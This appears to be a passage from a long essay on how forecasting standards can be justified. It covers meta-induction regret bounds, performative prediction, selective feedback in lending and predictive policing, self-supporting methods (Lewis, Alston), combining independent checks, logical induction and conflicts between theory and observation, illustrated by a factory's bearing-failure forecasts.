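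The forecaster's regret is the amount by which its total penalty exceeds that of the method that turns out to have been best. MIT's *Online Learning* (2008) gives a short proof that the regret can't exceed √((*T*/2) ln *N*), which makes the average regret per round at most

√(ln *N* / 2*T*)

The proof tracks the sum of all the weights. When the weighted average does badly, heavily weighted methods must have done badly too, so the sum shrinks. But the sum cannot fall below the weight of the best method, which shrinks only when that method makes errors. The forecaster therefore can't do much worse than the best method.

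| Rounds | 10 methods | 1,000 methods |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.107 | 0.186 |
| 1,000 | 0.034 | 0.059 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 0.019 |

Adding methods raises the limit only slightly, because the limit depends only on the logarithm of their number. These figures apply when the forecaster knows the number of rounds in advance. Schurz's version doesn't require this, and its limit for ten methods and 1,000 rounds is looser, about 0.085. For the Brier penalty, a more refined way of combining forecasts lowers the limit to ln *N* / (2*T*), or roughly 0.001.

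The guarantee makes no assumption about the future, so it would hold even if an opponent chose each outcome to make the forecaster wrong. It depends on averaging. A forecaster who instead copied the most successful method so far could be wrong every time, because the opponent could make each method fail as soon as the forecaster switched to it.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that any of the methods is good. If the best of the ten averages 0.30, the combined forecast may average as much as 0.334, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The factory should therefore include "always say 50%" among the methods. The theorem also requires an outcome after every forecast, so it doesn't apply to the 100 fault reports, for which no outcomes will ever arrive.

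### From meta-induction to ordinary induction

To answer Hume, Schurz needs a second step. Ordinary scientific prediction has so far done better than its rivals, such as astrology, so meta-induction now favours it. Schurz says that this isn't circular, because the theorem justifies meta-induction without relying on meta-induction's past success. In *Crossing Levels*, Leah Henderson (2023) questions whether the justification carries over from meta-induction to ordinary scientific prediction.

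Goodman's problem arises here too. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, describes methods that have agreed with ordinary induction on every prediction so far but will depart from it tomorrow, or the day after. They have the same record as ordinary induction, so they get the same weight. If ordinary induction gives tomorrow's event a 90% chance and one of these methods gives it 10%, the average is 50%, which is useless as a forecast even though both methods have perfect records.

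Tomorrow's outcome will count against one of the two, and the regret limit still holds. But other doubles may depart from induction later. Schurz would exclude them because they are more complicated to describe. Bakshi replies that preferring simple methods assumes that the world suits them, which is itself an inductive assumption. That objection seems right if the aim is to answer Hume. The problem matters less to a factory choosing between ten real forecasting models, since nobody will have built the doubles.

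Sterkenburg's objection matters more for the factory. He argues that meta-induction can justify following the best method for now, but not as a general policy. Schurz replies by extending the theory to forecasts of distant events. The methods he uses treat the order of events as irrelevant, so they apply equally to the next bearing and the thousandth from now. He concedes that laws meant to hold for all time need further principles. Treating the order as irrelevant is also a poor assumption for anything that wears out.

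### When a forecast changes the outcome

So far, the model's predictions have not affected how the bearings behave. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a forecast performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects borrowers to default may charge them more interest, which makes it harder for them to repay.

Suppose that when the bank forecasts a default rate of *p* for a group of borrowers and sets their interest rate accordingly, the actual default rate is 0.1 + 0.5*p*.

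| Forecast | Actual default rate | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 15% | 0.13 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| 40% | 30% | 0.22 |

Suppose a bank forecasts that 20% of a group of borrowers will default, sets their interest rate accordingly, and exactly 20% default. The bank's forecast is perfectly calibrated, so it has no reason to change anything, and it might infer that one in five of these borrowers can't manage a loan. But if it had forecast 0% and charged its lowest rate, only one in ten would have defaulted. The inference is false even though the forecast was correct, because the higher rate caused some of the defaults.

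Perdomo and colleagues call a forecasting model performatively stable if it is the best one for the outcomes that its own use brings about, as the 20% forecast is here. A model is performatively optimal if it gets the best score once its influence on the outcomes is included, as the 0% forecast does here. That forecast is wrong by ten points but scores better because outcomes are easier to predict when fewer borrowers default. A system trained to optimise this score would therefore have an incentive to make the world more predictable, whether or not that was good for anyone, although in this example it is good for the borrowers.

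Regular retraining leads to the stable forecast. Suppose a bank forecasts that 0% of borrowers will default, and 10% do. It then forecasts 10% and sees 15%, forecasts 15% and sees 17.5%, and so on, with the distance from 20% halving each time. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles like this if outcomes respond weakly enough to the forecasts. In a simple case like this one, that means the default rate changes by less than one percentage point for each point of change in the forecast.

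Meta-induction wouldn't find the better forecast either. While the bank acts on the 20% forecast, a rival method that always forecasts 0% gets a penalty of 0.20 against the bank's 0.16, so meta-induction gives the rival less weight. The regret limit compares methods only on the outcomes that actually happened, so it doesn't take into account that the rival's penalty would have been 0.10 if the bank had followed it.

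The bank has to vary its forecasts to discover how they influence defaults. It could treat some randomly chosen borrowers as 10% risks and others as 30% risks. It would see default rates of about 15% and 25%, and could infer that each extra percentage point in the forecast adds about half a point to the default rate. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, developed a two-stage method of this kind, which first estimates how outcomes respond to predictions and then chooses the model.

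A forecast can also lead people to prevent the event it predicts. If the factory's model gives a bearing an 80% chance of failing and an engineer replaces it, the bearing never fails. A simple comparison of forecasts with outcomes would count this useful warning as an error.

### Cases that nobody observes

No one can now know whether the bearing would have failed. This is selective feedback, in which a system's own decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. Banks have the same problem with the loan applicants they turn down.

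Suppose a bank rejects every applicant whose forecast chance of default is above 20%. It forecasts 30% for one group whose true rate is 10%, and 10% for another whose true rate is 30%. It lends to the second group, sees the defaults and corrects that forecast, but its error about the first group can last forever because it never lends to them. The bank's forecasts could end up perfectly calibrated across the loans it has made, while its record omits everyone it wrongly rejected. Neither more data of the same kind nor a better model trained only on past loans will fix this.

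The bank could find the error by lending to a few rejected applicants chosen at random. If it makes 50 such loans and five borrowers default, the estimated default rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 18%, calculated as for a checked sample of diagnoses. That is enough to reject the 30% forecast, though the bank loses money on the bad loans. Similar experiments may be unacceptable elsewhere, such as releasing randomly chosen prisoners or leaving a bearing in a machine that could kill someone.

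### Police patrols

Selective feedback becomes self-reinforcing when a system's predictions determine what it observes and it learns from those observations. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models a police force that sends officers where its past records predict crime. It represents the records as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day the force draws a ball, sends an officer to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the force adds another ball of that colour.

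Suppose both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, and a visiting officer has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in either. Because of past patrols, the urn starts with 60 balls for North and 40 for South. On an average day, the force adds 0.06 balls for North and 0.04 for South. North's expected share stays at 60%, so the new records seem to confirm the old ones. If North's crime rate is even slightly higher, the model eventually sends almost every patrol there, although South has nearly as much crime.

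Ensign and colleagues propose changing what enters the record. After discovering a crime, the force draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the second ball has the other neighbourhood's colour. A discovery in North therefore adds a ball 40% of the time, and one in South 60% of the time. On average, the force adds 0.024 balls for each neighbourhood (0.6 × 0.1 × 0.4 and 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.6), so the shares drift towards 50%. If the crime rates differ, the shares approach the ratio of the true rates.

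Residents' crime reports don't depend on where officers patrol. In Ensign and colleagues' model, these reports weaken the feedback but don't remove it. Reports can also be biased. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The Effect of Differential Victim Crime Reporting on Predictive Policing Systems*, ran a simulation based on survey data from Bogotá, in which victims in some districts were much less likely than others to report crimes. The predicted hot spots moved away from districts with a lot of crime and few reports, towards districts where more people reported crime.

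Evidence from real patrols is less clear. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed an experiment in Los Angeles that randomly assigned days to patrol maps drawn by an algorithm or by human analysts. They found no significant difference in the share of arrests from each racial or ethnic group. This counts against the claim that the algorithm's maps led to more biased arrests than the analysts' maps, at least during the trial. But the algorithm and the analysts had both learned from police records, so they could have shared any bias in those records.

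The factory can create the same loop with its pumps. If it sends fitters to check alignment only where the model predicts a misaligned shaft, every misaligned shaft they find will be on a pump the model flagged. Suppose it has 400 pumps and the model flags 100, of which 30 turn out to be misaligned. Without checking any of the other 300, the factory can't tell whether the model is finding most of the misaligned shafts or doing no better than picking pumps at random. If fitters also check 50 of the unflagged pumps, chosen at random, and find 15 misaligned, the rate is 30% in both groups, so the flags haven't helped the factory find misaligned shafts.

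## Whether a standard can support itself or another

When the fitters checked unflagged pumps, they got evidence that wasn't selected by the model's predictions. A system that can't get such evidence might still check whether a standard meets its own demands. The 18th-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought this kind of test ridiculous. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared it to asking a man whether he is honest, a question that an honest man and a liar would both answer with yes.

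Coherence easily meets its own standard, since the claim "coherent beliefs tend to be true" fits well into a coherent set of beliefs, but it fits just as well into a coherent set of false ones. If a method is used to check its own record, it will appear perfectly reliable. In logic, a fallacy can also be defended with a circular argument, and by Löb's theorem, a formal system's proof of its own consistency is a reason to distrust the system. Self-support is hardest to dismiss for predictive success, because predictions are checked against real events.

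### Induction and counter-induction

The inductive defence of induction is that inductive predictions have mostly come true, so they will mostly come true in future. People who argue this way have compared their predictions with what happened, whereas Roxanne never checked her fuel gauge against the tank. But, as Hume objected, they assume that past patterns will continue.

Lipton points out in *Tracking Track Records* that Hume didn't claim induction is generally unreliable, since he would have needed an inductive argument for that too. On Hume's view, even if ordinary inductions were somehow justified, an inductive defence of induction would still be illegitimate.

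The problem with the defence is that counter-induction, the method of expecting past patterns to reverse, can be defended in the same way. After seeing 95 of 100 bearings last, a counter-inductive forecaster predicts that the next one will fail, and is usually wrong. But the forecaster expects this pattern of mistakes to reverse too, and so concludes that the method will mostly succeed. Each new mistake strengthens the argument, so pointing to the mistakes won't persuade anyone who reasons this way.

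### Methods that rate themselves best

In 1971 the philosopher David Lewis, in *Immodest Inductive Methods*, asked whether a method should at least recommend itself. He called a method immodest if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. He compared methods to consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines. A reader would need to know which magazine to trust before using any of the rankings.

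Lewis thought immodesty a poor reason to trust a method. He borrowed the example of a fortune-teller who asks her crystal ball whether crystal-gazing is reliable and sees the answer "Yes". But a lack of immodesty is a good reason not to trust a method. If a magazine rates a competitor above itself, a reader who trusts the magazine should switch to the competitor. Stable trust therefore requires immodesty, but an immodest method can still be inaccurate.

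The Brier score shows how easily rival methods can all meet it. Suppose two models have the same information about a bearing, and Model A gives it a 30% chance of failing while Model B gives it 50%.

| | Expected penalty for saying 30% | Expected penalty for saying 50% |
|---|---|---|
| By Model A's probabilities | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| By Model B's probabilities | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Each model expects its own forecast to do better, and at least one of them is wrong about the bearing.

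Lewis found a case in which immodesty seemed much more selective. Carnap had studied a family of methods for estimating how common each kind of thing is. Each method adds λ imaginary observations, spread evenly over the kinds, to the real ones. With two kinds, such as bearings that fail and bearings that last, λ = 2 gives Laplace's rule. A larger λ makes the method learn more slowly, and with λ = 0 it uses only the observed frequency. Lewis proved that for any given sample, exactly one of these methods is immodest if we measure accuracy by Carnap's version of mean squared error.

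If the sample is empty or contains only one kind of thing, however, the immodest method is λ = 0. After a single bearing lasts, this method treats the next one as certain to last. Lewis considered this plainly unreasonable, but he kept the requirement of immodesty and suggested changing the measure of accuracy. Spielman's *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models* (1972) did so by leaving out circumstances that the evidence has already ruled out. Lewis reports in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974) that every method in the family is then immodest, whatever the evidence, so the test no longer selects among them.

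### Could the method have failed?

Alston was more hopeful about self-support. He accepted that a circular track record gives someone who wants to know which sources to trust "a stone instead of bread", but in *Perceiving God* (1991) he argued that some self-support is significant. By relying on our senses, together with memory and reasoning, we have learned to predict and control events and discovered how eyes and ears work. These successes were not guaranteed, and Alston thought a practice deserves some credit for supporting itself when it could have failed to.

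Whether passing its own test supports a standard depends on how it could have failed. Roxanne's procedure couldn't fail, so its result gives no support. A crystal ball asked whether it is truthful could have shown "No". If a ball that knows nothing answers at random, it shows "Yes" half the time, while a truthful ball always does, so "Yes" favours the truthful ball over the random one by a likelihood ratio of 2. But a ball whose every answer is false would also show "Yes", as would one that shows "Yes" whatever the question, so the answer is no evidence against either of them.

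Perception is better at revealing its own errors, but only some kinds. Goldman pointed out that if our eyesight were unreliable at random, it would give us many inconsistent beliefs and we would notice. Systematic errors might go unnoticed, however, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Similarly, Bondy notes in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure* that ordinary drivers check their fuel gauges without trying to, because the needle should fall as they drive and rise when they fill up. This check would expose a stuck gauge but not one that always reads slightly high.

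A method's support for itself is evidence of reliability only if a reliable method is more likely to support itself than an unreliable one. It isn't enough that the method could have failed its own test. A counter-inductive forecaster, for example, expects past patterns to reverse. If its predictions had mostly come true, it would have expected them to start failing, and its method would have failed the test. The method passed because its past predictions were mostly wrong.

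By this measure, Alston's argument has some force, because perception that produced random beliefs would probably not have led to successful predictions. But the argument can't rule out errors that don't affect those predictions, and it relies on induction for any conclusion about the future. Alston also offered a practical defence, that we have no alternative to our most basic ways of forming beliefs, but he later gave it up. That defence wouldn't apply to a factory choosing between diagnostic models, because the factory has alternatives.

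Bondy adds that if someone already has an independent reason to trust a source, a circular track record gives them no further reason to trust it.

### Combining two checks

One standard can provide the independent reason that another lacks. Suppose 60% of the factory's diagnoses are right, and a check passes 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, so it raises the odds that a diagnosis is right from 3:2 to 6.75:2, a probability of 77%. The table shows the results of putting 1,000 diagnoses through one check and then through a second with the same pass rates.

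| | Right ones remaining | Wrong ones remaining | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Passed the first check | 540 | 160 | 77% |
| Also passed an independent second check | 486 | 64 | 88% |
| Also passed a second check with the same blind spots | 540 | 160 | 77% |
| Also passed a second check with no shared blind spots | 486 | 0 | 100% |

The second check adds nothing if it passes exactly the same diagnoses as the first. Each check misses 160 wrong diagnoses, and if the two sets don't overlap, no wrong diagnosis gets through both, which is a better result than conditional independence would give. The factory therefore needs to know what share of the wrong diagnoses that passed the first check will also pass the second.

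Different standards can miss the same error. If a model attributes a bearing failure to a misaligned shaft when the real cause is a blocked grease line, the replacement bearing will also fail early, which will seem to confirm the diagnosis. The diagnosis may also fit well with three others that trace faults to the same contractor. Predictive success and coherence would then both support the wrong diagnosis, but measuring the shaft would reveal the error.

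### Looking for independence without an oracle

The factory might try to test whether its checks are independent by counting how often they agree. With the figures above, two independent checks would both pass 55% of all diagnoses and both reject 15%. They would disagree on the other 30%, with each check passing half of those.

But those percentages have another possible explanation. Suppose 60% of the diagnoses are long, and each check passes 90% of long diagnoses and 40% of short ones, whether or not the diagnosis is right. The checks would agree exactly as often as before, but they would be detecting length, and wouldn't help identify correct diagnoses unless long ones happened to be right more often.

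Adding more checks helps only partly. If a single hidden property explains all the agreement between four checks, nine unknown numbers determine the results: the share of diagnoses with the property, and each check's pass rate with and without it. The factory can observe 15 independent frequencies of pass-fail combinations, so the data can contradict this explanation and reveal that some checks share a further blind spot. Even if the data fit, the hidden property could be a diagnosis's length rather than its correctness.

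The factory can't tell from the pattern of passes alone whether the property is truth, but it can examine how each check works. Two models trained on the same manuals are more likely to err together than a vibration sensor and a model trained on manuals, which have little in common. The factory can also plant errors and see whether both checks miss the same ones, though planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones.

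Testing directly whether the two checks err independently requires knowing the correct answers for a sample of diagnoses. About 23% of the diagnoses that pass the first check are wrong, so engineers would have to inspect about 130 of them to find 30 errors. If the second check passed about 12 of those 30, that would be consistent with independence. If it passed all 30, the factory could stop using it.

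### Logical induction

In mathematics, proofs can supply the answers after predictions have been made. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this to combine consistency, prediction and proof in a single criterion. It describes a reasoner who assigns probabilities to mathematical statements while a slow process proves one theorem after another.

Ordinary probability theory sets too strict a requirement for this reasoner. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that is a logical fact, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2 before calculating anything. Garrabrant and colleagues relax the requirement by treating probabilities as the prices of shares that are worth $1 if a statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, computer programs called traders read the prices so far and buy or sell shares.

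Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader buys one share a day, and a proof is found on day 10. The trader has risked at most $5 by then, and gains 50 cents a day from then on, without end.

Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings after each day under every way of labelling the statements true or false that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. They say the trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it. A trader is efficient if the time needed to choose each day's trades grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of days.

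This is a weaker version of the ban on Dutch books. It lets traders win some money, but not an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount. Traders can profit from inconsistent prices without knowing which statements are true. For example, if "A or B" is a theorem, and shares in A and B cost 20 and 30 cents, ten of each cost $5 and will be worth at least $10, even if nobody ever proves either statement.

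Garrabrant and colleagues also built an algorithm that meets the criterion. It combines a growing number of traders, caps each trader's losses, and looks for prices at which the combination can gain almost nothing that day. Such prices always exist because the traders must adjust their orders smoothly as prices change. A trader who buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must therefore do neither at some price in between.

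In any market that meets the criterion, prices eventually reflect patterns before the proofs are found. For example, if an efficient program generates an endless list of theorems, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches $1, however long its proof takes. If nobody can efficiently predict distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

The calibration result concerns any efficiently generated list of statements that the axioms can prove or disprove. If infinitely many have prices near 80 cents, and the share of these that are true approaches a limit, that limit is near 80%. Dawid's forecaster is certain of being calibrated, but this theorem is about which statements are actually true. If the share never approaches a limit, the theorem guarantees only that it keeps returning to about 80%. Garrabrant and colleagues describe statements in blocks of 1, 10,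 100 and so on, where each block is entirely true or entirely false depending on a digit of π that is too hard to calculate. The right price is 50 cents, but near the end of every long block, the share of statements so far that are true will be far from 50%.

The self-trust result relates the market's current prices to its later ones. The probability the market assigns to a statement today, on the assumption that it will later price that statement above 95 cents, will eventually be at least about 95%. Garrabrant and colleagues worded the theorem to allow for statements about the market's own prices, such as "this statement will cost less than 50 cents on day 100". With one such statement for each day, the prices approach 50 cents so closely that no efficient trader can predict whether they will be above or below it.

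This kind of self-trust resembles immodesty. The trust is warranted in the long run for a logical inductor, but a system that is dogmatically certain of all its answers would also trust its later answers.

None of these results helps someone who has to use a price today. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that changing the prices on any finite number of days never affects whether a market meets the criterion. A market that meets it would still do so if someone set every price to zero for the first million days. No finite record of prices can therefore show whether a market meets the criterion.

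There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any statement and any price level below $1, such as 99 cents, and give a deadline after which the statement's price would stay above that level if the statement were provable. We could then find out whether a statement is provable by searching for a proof while watching its price. If the statement is provable, the search will find a proof. If it isn't, its price will settle below $1, and we will eventually see it below one of the levels after that level's deadline. But no program can decide for every statement whether it is provable, so no program can supply the deadlines. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use.

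The oracle never settles the bet on some statements. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) gives a simple example of how finite checks can mislead. "Some number is at least as large as every number" is true of every finite list of numbers but false of the numbers as a whole. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) applies similar ideas to decisions, where rewards can come sooner than proofs. It requires an agent to keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis and to follow those that yield the high rewards they predict. This is close to the bank's remedy of lending to a few rejected applicants, but this requirement too applies to an endless series of decisions.

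### When standards conflict

Suppose four diagnoses, the installation dates and the pattern of repairs fit together and make it 95% likely that a contractor misaligned the shafts of four pumps at the factory. A new bearing in one of these pumps has a 99% chance of failing within three months if the theory is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong. Three months later, a technician reports that the bearing is fine.

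One argument for giving up the theory is that it made a definite prediction about something the model couldn't influence, and the prediction failed. If the report is certainly right, the likelihood ratio is 0.01/0.80, or 1 to 80, and the probability of the theory falls from 95% to 19%. If a factory always explained away such failures, no result of its investigation could count against its theory.

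The argument for keeping the theory is that reports can be wrong too. If 5% of reports describe the wrong pump and so give the wrong result, the theory still has a probability of 59%. Whether a failed prediction is enough to reject a theory therefore depends on how often technicians make mistakes. A second, independent report that the bearing is fine would lower the probability to 23%, but a copy of the first report would leave it at 59%.

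The 95% also needs checking. Suppose it came from even odds and four diagnoses, each of which roughly doubled the odds (a likelihood ratio of 2.1). If the model made all four by applying the same sentence in a manual, together they may be no stronger evidence than one. The theory would then have started at 68%, and the technician's report, even with its 5% error rate, would reduce it to 14%. So the size of a web of beliefs is a strong reason to keep it after a surprise only if its parts have separate sources.

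When observations have conflicted with a theory, scientists have sometimes been right to keep the theory and sometimes right to replace it. In the 19th century, Uranus did not follow the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and inferred that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated it would be. Le Verrier later explained a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit in the same way, but nobody ever found the planet he proposed. In 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity.

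Both of Le Verrier's explanations fitted what astronomers already knew and also predicted where they would find something new. The factory can test its own excuses in the same way. If it supposes that the bearing survived because a fitter realigned the shaft without recording it, it should measure the shaft's alignment.
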